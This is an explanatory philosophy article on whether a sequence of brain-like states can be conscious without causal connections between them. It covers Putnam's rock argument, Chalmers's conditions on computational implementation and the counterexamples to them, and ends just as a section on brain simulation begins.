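# Can a pattern of brain-like states be conscious if nothing in it causes anything else?

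## Background: states, mappings and causes

A working brain passes through a long sequence of states, in which the firing of some nerve cells makes others fire or stay silent a moment later. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether what matters for consciousness is the sequence itself, meaning the pattern of which cells are active when, or the way each state causes the next. An ordinary brain has both. In some thought experiments, the same sequence occurs but no state in it causes any other. For example, someone might force the cells through a recorded sequence, the cells might fire in the right order by chance, or an observer might interpret an object that has nothing to do with brains as going through the sequence. Whether anything would be conscious in such a case depends partly on what consciousness requires and partly on what causation is.

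"Conscious" here means phenomenally conscious. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, report and action, and from self-consciousness, which is awareness of oneself as a subject. The distinction matters for the cases below because a brain forced through a recorded sequence of states could still move its owner's mouth to report a pain, and the report would not show whether anyone feels the pain.

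### Functional roles, mappings and traces

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes, that causes wincing and complaint, and that interacts in certain ways with beliefs and desires. What the state is made of does not matter, just as a titanium heart is still a heart if it pumps blood. Computational functionalism is the narrower view that these roles are computational, so carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Campero and colleagues caution that nobody has precisely defined "computational organisation", and much of the dispute depends on how the term is defined.

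Implementation is the relation between a physical system, such as a brain or a chip, and an abstract computation that the system actually carries out. The most permissive theory of implementation goes back to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls it the "simple mapping account". A mapping is a rule that pairs physical states with the states of a computation. On this account, a system performs a computation if, under some mapping, its physical states follow one another in the order the computation prescribes. The account allows any mapping, however contrived, and Putnam later used this freedom to argue that a rock runs any program.

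Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, attributed the problem to the difference between a machine and its trace. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a table fixing which state follows which. Its trace is the list of states it goes through in one run. The table usually includes transitions that a given run does not use, such as one from state C to state D when the machine never enters C. Every system that implements the automaton will produce the trace if it starts in the right state, but a system can produce the trace without implementing the automaton. Chalmers therefore required two things of an implementation. The transitions that occur must be reliable, so that the system would move from the first state to the second however it came to be in the first. The transitions that do not occur on this run must also have counterparts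 in the physical system. Both requirements are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what would have happened had things been different.

### Two neurons and four ways to get the same log

An example with two neurons shows the difference. Neuron A takes its values from a sensor, and neuron B copies A one step later. A six-step log, with 1 for firing and 0 for silence, might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
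|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From step 2 on, each entry for B equals the entry for A one column to the left. The log is a trace, and at least four quite different systems could have produced it.

The first is the live circuit, in which a fibre runs from A to B and a pulse in A makes B fire at the next step.

In the second, a playback, someone has cut the fibre and attached a device that stores both rows of the log. The device drives A from one row and B from the other. This is a small-scale replay, since an outside device takes each part through its recorded states.

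The third case has neither a fibre nor a device. Each neuron fires or stays silent at random because of its own internal noise, and the two happen to match. If both values are equally likely, B will copy A through all five transitions in one of every 32 runs on average.

The fourth system is a stone lying outdoors on a day of patchy cloud. Its temperature at six successive moments is 14.1, 14.6, 14.4, 15.0, 15.3 and 14.9 degrees. An observer writes a mapping after the fact in which 14.1 stands for "A fires, B is silent", 14.6 stands for "A is silent, B fires", and so on for the other four temperatures. Under this mapping, the stone has gone through exactly the states in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler example, in which an observer reads the successive temperatures of a rock warming in the morning sun as 0, 1, 0, 1.

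This log happens to contain all four possible combinations of values for A and B. A reader who already knew that B took its value from the earlier state of the pair could work out the whole copying rule from it. The other three systems therefore fail because they don't meet Chalmers's demand for reliability, not because the record has gaps. In each of them the right value follows, but not because of what came before. A record of a real brain would also have enormous gaps, because any stretch of activity includes only a tiny fraction of the brain's possible states.

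### Flipping A

The obvious way to tell the systems apart is to interfere with them. Neuron A fires at step 4. Suppose an experimenter silences it at that moment, changes nothing else, and checks B at step 5.

| System | What gives B its value at step 5 | B at step 5 after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Live circuit | A at step 4 | Changes from 1 to 0 |
| Playback | B's own row in the device | Stays at 1 |
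| Unconnected neurons | B's own noise | Stays at 1 |
| Stone and mapping | Sun, cloud and the observer's mapping | Depends on the weather |

Only the live circuit passes. The stone has no part that is A, so the nearest thing to silencing A while leaving B alone is to cool the stone from 15.0 degrees to 14.4, the temperature that stands for "both silent". To behave like the circuit, the stone would then have to move to one of the three temperatures that stand for a silent B. But its next temperature depends on the sky. If it warms by 0.3 degrees, as it did in the original run, it reaches 14.7, which isn't in the mapping. An object that went through its states as regularly as a clock would be harder to rule out.

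An intervention sets a variable from outside to see what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for one, drawn from the work of the philosopher James Woodward. In the two-neuron case, the experimenter's probe must take over A entirely, affect B only through A, have no cause that also affects B by another route, and leave B's other causes unchanged. An experimenter who "flips A" in the playback by loading a different recording breaks the second condition, because the new recording changes B's row too.

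An observer who only watched the live circuit and the playback could not tell them apart, however long they watched. Suppose the device plays thousands of recordings from live runs. In both systems, the probability that B fires at step 5 is 1 when A has fired at step 4, and 0 when it has not. The difference appears only when the experimenter sets A, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with the operator *do*. In the live circuit, P(B₅ = 1 | do(A₄ = 0)) is 0. In the playback, it equals P(B₅ = 1), the share of recordings in which B's row has a 1 at that point. For the same reason, turning a barometer's needle cannot prevent a storm, even though a falling needle predicts storms well. The randomly firing neurons are easier to detect because they would soon stop matching the live circuit over repeated runs, though a single log would not distinguish them from the other systems.

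### What it is for B to depend on A

The test detects whether a later state causally depends on an earlier one, that is, whether changing the earlier state would have changed the later one. The separate question of what makes such a dependence real has three main answers.

The oldest account of causation is the regularity account. David Hume held in 1739 that a cause comes before its effect, lies next to it in space and time, and is of a type that is always followed by events of the effect's type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), this view posits no further link between the two, neither a power in the cause nor a necessary connection. John Stuart Mill added that the regularity must be a law of nature. Frank Ramsey and David Lewis later explained laws as the generalisations in whichever summary of the world's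 facts best combines simplicity with information. The playback is a difficulty for the simple version, since A's firing is always followed by B's firing while A does nothing to B. The account also has an odd result for the randomly matching neurons, because whether A's pulse caused B's depends on how such neurons behave in other places and at other times. The regularity account is the plainest example of a correlation-only account of causation, meaning any view on which patterns of what occurs together fix all the causal facts.

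Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals instead of regularities. An event *e* depends causally on a distinct event *c* if *e* would have occurred had *c* occurred, and would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. When both events did occur, only the second condition needs checking, and Lewis checked it by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which *c* is absent. Had A been silent at step 4, B in the live circuit would have been silent at step 5. In the playback, B would have fired anyway, because the recording would have been the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, Lewis held the past fixed until about the moment of the change. This rules out backtracking, which here would mean arguing that if A had been silent, the recording must have been different, and so B would have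 been silent too. Lewis defined causation itself as a chain of such dependences, which allows for cases with a backup. If a spare cell would trigger B whenever A failed, B would have fired without A, yet A's pulse still caused B's firing through the signal in the fibre. The flip test, applied only to A and B, would miss this.

Pearl and Woodward built their interventionist account of causation around this test. They describe a system by equations, each standing for a separate mechanism, and an intervention replaces one equation while leaving the others alone. The live circuit has the equation B(t+1) := A(t). In the playback, one equation sets A from A's row and another sets B from B's row. Both sets of equations yield the same values without intervention, but setting A to a different value changes the next value of B only in the live circuit. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) point out in *Minimal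 Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* that the sign ":=" marks a direction that ordinary physical laws lack. A dynamical law often lets one calculate the past from the future as easily as the reverse, so the asymmetry between cause and effect comes from intervention. Defenders of the account accept that it cannot reduce causation to something non-causal, because an intervention is already a causal process.

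Someone who thinks causation is just correlation can therefore use the flip test consistently. Lewis is one example. His counterfactuals depend partly on the laws of nature, which he treats as summaries of what actually happens. All three accounts can agree that the live circuit passes without settling what in the world makes it pass. Humeanism, the view that the arrangement of local qualities in space and time fixes every fact, including causal facts, could therefore still raise separate problems for theories of mind.

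### What consciousness might need

The philosophical positions concern the same four systems at the scale of a whole brain, so they don't require anyone to believe that two neurons have experiences. They are about which physical facts go together with experience, and they leave open what experience ultimately is. A dualist could hold any of them, since the laws connecting matter to mind might link experience to patterns, causes or living tissue.

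The pattern alone is enough for consciousness, according to the most permissive position. Computational functionalism combined with the simple mapping account implies this position, on which the scaled-up stone is conscious, as the brain is. A more cautious defender could accept that consciousness occurs in the playback and the lucky match, where real neurons fire in the real order, but not in the stone, because its pattern exists only through the observer's mapping.

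Others require the pattern together with its counterfactual structure. Chalmers's conditions on implementation belong in this group, as does the view Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma call intrinsic computational functionalism. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, concede that an isolated trajectory fits many computations. For example, the same sequence of voltages can be Beethoven's Fifth under one labelling and a series of stock prices under another. But they argue that a real computing mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories, and that interventions reveal this organisation whatever labels anyone uses. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add that the division into states must be the system's own, which means it must make a difference to how the system behaves when disturbed, rather than being chosen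 by an observer. They claim only that consciousness would require all this if it is computational at all.

The main objection to this second position is that it makes experience depend on things that never happen. Campero and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Colin Klein, among others, the argument that computation depends on what could have happened, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Klein points to anaesthetics, which presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, rather than by acting on cells that would have stayed silent anyway. People persuaded by this can hold that consciousness needs only the actual causal process. Suppose the fibre from A to B has a fault that would block the signal if A fired three times in a row, which A never does in the six-step log. The circuit no longer fully implements "B copies A", but every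 pulse that passed from A to B did so exactly as before. The fault could in principle affect experience if unused capacities count, but not if only the actual process counts.

The actual-process view also has a difficulty. On both Lewis's account and the interventionist one, "A's pulse caused B's pulse" is partly a statement about what would have happened otherwise. Defenders of the actual-process view must either accept counterfactuals about the events that took place and explain why the others are irrelevant, or find an account of causal production that doesn't use counterfactuals. Not everyone shares the starting intuition, either. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by a system's causal structure, including elements that are inactive at the time.

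The last group ties consciousness to a particular physical or biological substrate. Ma and Kanai mention John Searle, who held that consciousness depends on the specific causal powers of brains, and Anil Seth and Evan Thompson, who link it to metabolism and the way living things maintain themselves. Other candidates include the brain's electromagnetic field. On these views, passing the flip test is not enough for consciousness, because a transistor copy of the circuit passes as well as the original neurons do. These views also leave open whether the playback is conscious. Neurons controlled by a device still burn energy, keep themselves alive and generate fields, so a substrate theorist has to decide whether living tissue can be conscious when something outside it drives its activity.

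## A rock read as running any program

The stone in the two-neuron example matched the log only because an observer had paired its six temperatures with six states of the circuit. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that such a pairing exists for practically any object and any program. He stated this as a theorem that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) realises every finite-state automaton. If carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, and a rock carries out every computation, then rocks are conscious. Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind.

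### Putnam's proof

The proof starts from Putnam's argument that no ordinary object is in the same total state twice. An object's total state is a complete description of its physical makeup at one moment. Natural clocks in the object's surroundings keep sending it electromagnetic and gravitational signals, so its state always differs in some way from every earlier one. Chalmers points out that several signals might cancel out and let an object return to an earlier state. He accepts the claim anyway, because the theorem would be troubling even if it applied only to objects that never repeat a state.

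Putnam's example follows an object, which can be a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. He divided this time into one-minute intervals and grouped the rock's total states by interval, so that s₁ contains all the total states from the first minute, s₂ all those from the second, and so on up to s₇. Because the rock never repeats a total state, its state at any moment belongs to exactly one group.

Putnam next chose an automaton with two states, A and B, that moves from A to B and back forever. He then defined two physical states of the rock as disjunctions, which are states joined by "or". The rock is in state *a* when it is in s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* when it is in s₂ or s₄ or s₆. If *a* stands for A and *b* for B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A over the seven minutes, as the automaton would.

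Another grouping of the same seven minutes gives another program. The last row below belongs to an automaton that cycles through three states.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical group | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

The rock is the same in both cases. The general method is to work out on paper the sequence of states an automaton will go through, divide the time into as many intervals as there are steps in the sequence, and match each interval, in order, to a state. Whoever writes the mapping therefore has to run the program first.

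Putnam also needed *a* to bring about *b*, because an implementation should mirror causes as well as sequences. He imagined a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the rock's state at one moment and everything that acts on the rock from outside afterwards. This being could calculate that the rock will be in the next group a minute later. Chalmers objects that if predicting the next group requires knowing what will act on the rock from outside, the rock's present state does not determine what comes next.

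### Searle's wall

John Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, spells out the reasoning. A computer runs a word processor because its electrical activity has a certain structure. A brick wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so some pattern in their activity almost certainly has that structure too.

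Searle never identified the pattern, and a sceptic could fairly ask him to. Putnam's method can construct one, for small objects as well as large ones. Searle also had a slightly different aim, which was to show that computation depends on an observer's interpretation and is not part of physics. The philosopher Jack Copeland named the claim "Searle's Theorem". *Do Walls Compute After All?* (Scheutz 1998) discusses Copeland's version, on which every object is a digital computer under some description. The idea predates both arguments. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* mentions a case from the 1970s, usually credited to Ian Hinckfuss, in which a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being.

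### What the rock would have done

Chalmers answered that Putnam had matched only a trace, and that the rock meets neither of Chalmers's two requirements for an implementation. It fails the reliability requirement because Putnam defined its states from what happened between 12:00 and 12:07 that day. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered total states outside the seven groups, to which the mapping assigns no meaning. An open system is by definition exposed to such disturbances, and Putnam relied on that exposure to show that the rock never repeats a total state.

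The rock also lacks counterparts for transitions that the run never uses. If a rule takes C to D but the run never reaches C, Putnam's recipe pairs no physical state with C. If someone labels an arbitrary state of the rock C, nothing suggests that a rock in that state would go on to D. In logic, "whenever the rock is in C, it moves to D" is true if the rock is never in C, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true if the room has no unicorns. Chalmers doesn't let the rock satisfy the rule this way, because he requires that it would move to D if it were in C.

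Putnam had considered a reply along these lines and objected that such claims depend on a vague idea of which possible worlds are most like ours, as they do in Lewis's theory of causation. Chalmers's conditionals don't require comparing worlds, because they cover all situations in which the system is in the first state, or perhaps most of them, however similar those situations are to the actual one. A law of gravity likewise covers every pair of masses.

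The requirement reflects the view that a system can think only if it could have gone through different states. Chalmers writes that a wind-up toy or a video recording could go through the same states as a person's life, yet neither would think, because neither could have gone differently. This view is easier to accept for intelligence than for experience. Mark Bishop later argued this point by imagining a machine that loses its unused transitions while its actual run stays the same.

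### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then showed that his own reply fails to rule out trivial implementations. Both of the rock's faults are easy to repair with a clock and a dial. A clock, in his sense, is any part that reliably goes through a series of distinct states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part with many possible settings that stays where someone sets it. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial. He proved that any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without input.

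Suppose an automaton goes from state A to B, B to A, C to D, and D to A. The notation [3, 1] means the physical state in which the clock shows 3 and the dial is at 1. In the actual run, the dial is at 1.

| Clock | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 (actual) | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 (never used) | C | D | A | B | A |

State A is now the disjunction of [1, 1], [3, 1], [5, 1], [3, 2], [5, 2] and similar later entries. From any of these, the next tick of the clock takes the object to an entry marked B. The rule for C also holds, although the actual run never reaches C. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock showed 1, the object would have been in C and then in D. Every conditional that Chalmers asked for is therefore true. A larger automaton may need more dial settings, and a clock that never runs out avoids the problem that entries in the last column have no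 next state.

Placing a wristwatch inside the rock is enough to satisfy the counterfactuals. Sprevak observes that before this was shown, many philosophers thought counterfactuals decisively answered Putnam, and Chalmers had earlier said they were all that was needed to answer him. The flip test from the two-neuron case has the same limitation when a system's state has no parts, because there is then no A to flip while leaving B alone.

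Chalmers concluded that an automaton without input is too simple to describe a mind. Its possible histories form a single line of states ending in a loop, or a few such lines that may join. If the automaton has input, the same state can lead to different next states depending on that input. He applied this conclusion even to a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, because their visual cortex would still respond if something stimulated it.

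Putnam had already accepted that inputs and outputs restrict the mapping, since a rock takes no keystrokes and prints no text. His weaker claim was that any object with the right input and output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. The claim fails as stated because nothing guarantees the right transitions under different inputs. Chalmers repaired this claim too, by adding an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, as a tape recorder would. An object with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that shares its input and output behaviour.

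One of his examples compares two machines that always output zero. The first does nothing else, while the second tests each number it receives for primality before outputting zero. If the first machine is given a dial and a recorder, it also implements the second, because each possible sequence of inputs has its own physical state, and the mapping can pair that state with whatever stage the prime tester would have reached. Likewise, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances implement the same automata if both carry a video camera and a dial in their pockets. Functionalism would then differ very little from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is a matter of behaving in certain ways.

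### States with separate parts

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values, one for each part, and its rules determine each part's next value from the present values of the parts and any input. The two-neuron circuit is a small example with the state [A, B]. To implement such an automaton, an object must have a separate physical region for each part and respond correctly to every combination of values the regions could take.

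A system of *n* parts with two possible values each has 2ⁿ combinations of values, and each combination needs a conditional stating what would follow it. The table below gives the numbers for automata without input, and its last column counts the possible sets of rules.

| Parts | Combinations, each needing a conditional | Possible sets of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,777,216 |
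| 4 | 16 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸² |

Three hundred two-valued parts have more combinations of states than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a one-second run in millisecond steps passes through at most a thousand of them. If an object had ten such parts, labelled in advance, and its transitions were random, the chance that it followed a given set of rules would be about 1 in 10³⁰⁸². A real circuit can meet the same requirement because each part responds to only a few others. If each of 100 parts depends on only three others, 800 local conditionals fix the whole circuit's behaviour, and all 10³⁰ conditionals about combinations follow from them.

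The numbers by themselves would not exclude the wristwatch, because a dial can have any number of settings. Sprevak shows how to turn a list of values into a single number by using them as exponents of primes and multiplying the results. For the two neurons, [0, 0] becomes 2⁰ × 3⁰ = 1, [1, 0] becomes 2, [0, 1] becomes 3 and [1, 1] becomes 6. An automaton with the states 1, 2, 3 and 6 has all the same transitions but no parts, so a clock and a dial implement it. Only the requirement for separate regions can therefore exclude the wristwatch. An experimenter must be able to set A's region and B's region independently, and the mapping must still give the right result for the combination.

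Chalmers tried to defeat his own definition. He first imagined a system in which each region keeps a record of its own history. This fails because a region's next value usually depends on other regions, whose values it has not recorded. He then let every region copy the records of all the regions at each step. That works for any automaton, but with three regions, each record triples in length at every step. After 100 steps it is 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. A system with as many parts as a brain would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

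He concluded that no physically possible object is likely to implement a complex automaton of this kind by such a trick. He still thought his definition wrongly counted the oversized system as an implementation. He suggested adding a condition that one uniform mechanism must underlie each transition, or that the states must be causally relevant to what the system does, but he left the details to others.

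### Cases the remedy lets in

False implementations can be small. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* describes one that uses a scale with weights of 1, 2 and 4 grams at three different spots. Each weight stands for a binary digit, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is absent. The pointer has a different position for every total from 0 to 7. The positions for 2, 3, 5 and 7 stand for "prime", and the others stand for "not prime".

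The scale passes Chalmers's test because the weights occupy separate regions, anyone can add or remove one without touching the others, and every combination moves the pointer to the correct label. But the scale only adds the weights, and whoever labelled the dial already knew which numbers are prime. Mallah notes that the presence of a weight may even stand for 1 at some spots and 0 at others, so an empty scale with eight spots "computes" that 17 is prime.

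The masses become enormous again if more weights are added. With 100 weights starting at one gram, the heaviest would have about a hundred times the mass of the Earth, and starting lighter would require an impossibly precise pointer. So the scale shows that the definition goes wrong even at modest sizes, although Chalmers had hoped that only astronomical cases would cause trouble. It doesn't show that rocks contain whole minds.

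Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, similarly argues that nothing in Chalmers's formalism limits how complicated a single transition can be, so a combinatorial-state automaton can perform any computation in one step. The scale's prime test is an example. Brown adds that without further restrictions such automata could "compute" functions that no computer can, and that finite ones without input have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers introduced the formalism to avoid.

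Sprevak attacks the requirement of separate regions. He takes an object with several neighbouring regions. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's theorem it implements every finite-state automaton. He then treats whatever crosses the borders between regions as the regions' inputs and outputs, under any mapping that fits. The object as a whole goes through the states of a combinatorial automaton, and its regions are separate, as required.

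This construction is less damaging than the scale. Putnam's theorem covers only the sequence of states that actually occurs, and Sprevak says, without giving details, that it isn't hard to make the transitions hold in other circumstances too. Getting a region to respond correctly when someone changes its neighbour is harder. If the border carries a record of the neighbour's state, the records seem likely to grow as they did in Chalmers's own counterexample.

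### Cases it leaves out, and cases it counts twice

Sprevak's stronger objection is that requiring separate regions may exclude real computers, which can lack them. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different values through the same space. Early computers stored data as pulses travelling through one tube of mercury and told the pulses apart by their timing. A modern operating system moves data in memory during a calculation, so a computer simulating a brain may not have parts that correspond to neurons. Chalmers had noticed the problem of moving data and suggested either a looser condition of independence or a two-stage definition, with one automaton implementing another.

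The formalism also blurs distinctions that matter to computer scientists. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a tape that holds data and a head that follows instructions. A combinatorial-state automaton represents both as entries in a single list, so an object could implement the list without having anything like a separate memory and processor. Miłkowski (2011) likewise faults Chalmers for paying too little attention to what is actually implemented. Others doubt that the brain implements computations at all. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, an online defence of the book *The Idealized Mind*, holds that computational models of the brain give no evidence that nervous systems literally compute.

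Shagrir accepts that very few objects implement complex combinatorial automata, but he argues that an object that implements one might also implement another of equal complexity. He describes an electrical gate with two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) or high (5 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

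| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The gate computes AND in the third column, where the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR in the fourth, where the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings use the same voltages on the same wires, hold for all inputs and involve no strange disjunctions. An engineer could combine such gates into one machine that implements two large automata at once.

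Shagrir argues that if the right automaton is enough for a mind, a single machine could have two minds. Another of his gates computes AND under both readings, but 3 volts on each input wire counts as two zeros under one reading and two ones under the other. With such gates, a machine could implement the same automaton twice, in different states. One mind might see a ball as entirely red while the other sees it as entirely blue. Chalmers had already accepted that one lump of matter might host several minds, as when a computer runs two programs. Shagrir's case is new because the two automata share every gate. He doesn't claim that brains are like this, and he admits he has no proof that an automaton sufficient for a mind could share its gates with another.

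### Natural states

The most common response to Putnam is that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a real physical state. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* observes that defenders of the computational theory of mind have generally accepted that unrestricted mappings would ruin the theory, so they have added restrictions. *Computation in Context* (2024) still describes the simple mapping account as attractive at first sight, partly because it fits many kinds of computational model.

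Chalmers chose not to object that the rock's states are unnatural, because he saw no objective line between natural states and the rest, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter. Physics uses disjunctive states too. Sprevak gives the example of a rock's thermal energy, which can be the same for a vast number of quite different arrangements of molecules. The states of an ordinary computer are also disjunctions of electrical signals in different components.

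Several philosophers have tried to limit what counts as implementing a program. According to Shagrir, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that the physical states grouped under one computational state should resemble one another. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* offers a condition on when two physical states count as the same computational state. Scheutz (2001), in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?*, gives a new formal definition of implementation. Shagrir reports that it starts from a fixed physical theory, such as circuit theory, that already sorts physical states into types. The causal structure among those types determines one characteristic automaton, and the object implements only automata no more complex than this one. On this definition, a rock described in everyday physical terms implements very little, though it might implement far more if described in terms of quantum mechanics.

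Scheutz accepts that, as a result, his definition no longer separates certain systems that can match each other's behaviour step for step but differ in internal structure, so two systems can be computationally alike while differing in causal complexity. Shagrir worries about the choice of theory. A computer scientist may choose circuit theory because it suits the machine's purpose, but a functionalist who wants to explain minds can't choose one description for brains and another for rocks on the grounds that brains have minds.

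Under Ma and Kanai's intrinsic computational functionalism (2026), the observer doesn't choose how to divide a system into states. The division must reflect differences in how the system itself behaves when disturbed. On a natural reading, Putnam's rock then doesn't run the program, because no disturbance reveals anything that s₁ and s₃ have in common but s₂ lacks. Shagrir's gate would have three states, because all three voltage bands affect the output, and at the finest level it would be neither an AND gate nor an OR gate. But Shagrir had already objected to tying minds to an object's characteristic automaton. If some of a person's neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two, the automaton would change, and the person would supposedly no longer have a mind. Supporters of an intrinsic account would have to say which coarser descriptions also count.

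*Are algorithms always arbitrary?* divides the problem into three choices: where to draw the boundary around a set of causes, which events to treat as inputs and outputs, and what meaning to give their states. It argues that some computational theories of consciousness withstand some of the challenges these choices raise. Better rules about disjunctions would help mainly with the third choice.

A more radical answer makes meaning part of computation. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir defends the view that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, which rocks and hurricanes lack. Sprevak also thinks that what a part represents may settle whether it is independent of the others. On this view the rock doesn't compute, but computation can also explain less. If representing something requires a mind, a theory that explains minds by computation is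 circular.

### Who does the computing

In both the scale and the rock, the computing seems to be done in constructing the mapping. To make this precise, Mallah forbids mappings in which the physical state behind a value reveals more than the value itself does about the earlier values that controlled it. For example, if the pointer is at 5, anyone who knows how scales work can tell that the 1-gram and 4-gram weights are present. The label "prime" reveals much less, since it fits four different combinations of weights. Mallah also forbids mappings in which the physical state behind one part reveals the present values of other parts.

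These rules exclude the prime-testing scale and the wristwatch. Applied strictly, they would also exclude many machines that really do compute, because a real output voltage varies slightly with the inputs. Mallah therefore lets neighbouring physical values with the same label count as one value. A scale labelled "at least 4 grams" or "less than 4 grams" would pass, because each label covers a single unbroken range. The prime labels are scattered along the dial, so merging neighbours does little to make the prime-testing scale pass.

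Another proposal is to count only simple mappings. For the live two-neuron circuit, the mapping is "a pulse is 1, silence is 0", however long the run lasts. The stone's mapping is a table that needs a new entry for every temperature. Each entry picks one of four states, which takes two bits, so the six-step log takes 12 bits. A one-second log of a thousand neurons in millisecond steps would take a million bits, all of them in the table. A contributor to *The conscious tape*, an online discussion, compares such a table to encrypting a message with a random key of the same length, where the key alone contains no information about the message. The contributor concludes that any consciousness would belong to the system that uses the table, not to the rock. Another participant had raised the case by citing the computer scientist Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which calls such mappings "joke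 interpretations".

How simple a mapping is depends on the language used to state it. Putnam's mapping would be short in a language with a single word for "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". Mathematicians have shown that switching between general programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as runs grow longer. But for any one finite run, someone could build the whole log into the language and so make the mapping short.

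The wristwatch is a harder case because its mapping is short in any ordinary language: "run the automaton from the start that the dial selects, for as many steps as the clock shows". But the mapping takes time to apply. To read the millionth state from the watch, an interpreter has to run the computation up to that point and learns nothing from the watch except when to stop.

In a 2011 essay on philosophy and computational complexity, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson based a criterion on this kind of computational work. Suppose someone says that a waterfall plays chess, given a suitable translation of its motion into moves. Aaronson conjectured that any chess program that uses the waterfall could be replaced by one that doesn't, plays equally well and needs about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whereas using an actual chess computer would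 save the program a great deal of work.

This convincingly explains why people don't use rocks as computers. It is less obvious that how much work an interpreter must do bears on whether the thing interpreted feels anything. Cryptographers can already make a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. If such a computer ran the right program for a mind and someone then destroyed the key, no one could use its states, and it would do no better on Aaronson's test than the waterfall. But its parts would still affect one another exactly as before, so people who think consciousness depends on what happens inside a system would hardly expect destroying the key to end it.

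## A brain simulated on a digital computer

A computer running a brain simulation produces each state from the one before, so a short rule fixed before the run starts is enough to read brain states from it. Putnam's mapping for the rock, by contrast, needed a separate entry for every minute. For this reason, few people dismiss the simulation as they dismiss the rock. The main dispute is whether causes arranged as they are in a computer can produce consciousness, as causes in a brain do.

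### What happens inside the machine

A simulation of the two-neuron circuit could use two memory cells, with a high charge for firing and a low charge for silence. At each step, the processor copies cell A's old value into cell B and writes the sensor's new value into A. If an engineer pauses the program at step 4, changes A from high to low, and resumes the program, the processor reads a low charge from A, different transistors switch, and B ends up low at step 5. The simulation passes the flip test because one physical event in the machine leads to another.

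A simulator of a whole brain might go through 10¹¹ neurons in turn. For each one, it fetches the values of the neurons that feed it, multiplies them by the strengths of the connections, adds them up and stores the result. If someone changes the stored value of a single neuron, the sums change for every neuron it feeds, and some of those neurons will start or stop firing. The program may move data around in memory as it runs, but then the machine has to keep a record of where each value is, so the observer doesn't have to invent one.

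A familiar objection is that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Kanai and Ma reply that this confuses several relations. A climate model represents a storm because people read its numbers as pressures and wind speeds. In an implementation, the machine itself has to make the right transitions. A duplicate also shares the original's physical makeup. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet because wetness requires duplication. Kanai and Ma argue that consciousness might not require it, so anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to name a structure that the brain has and the simulation lacks. They don't claim that every simulation is conscious, or that any present computer has the relevant structure.

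### The same organisation in another material

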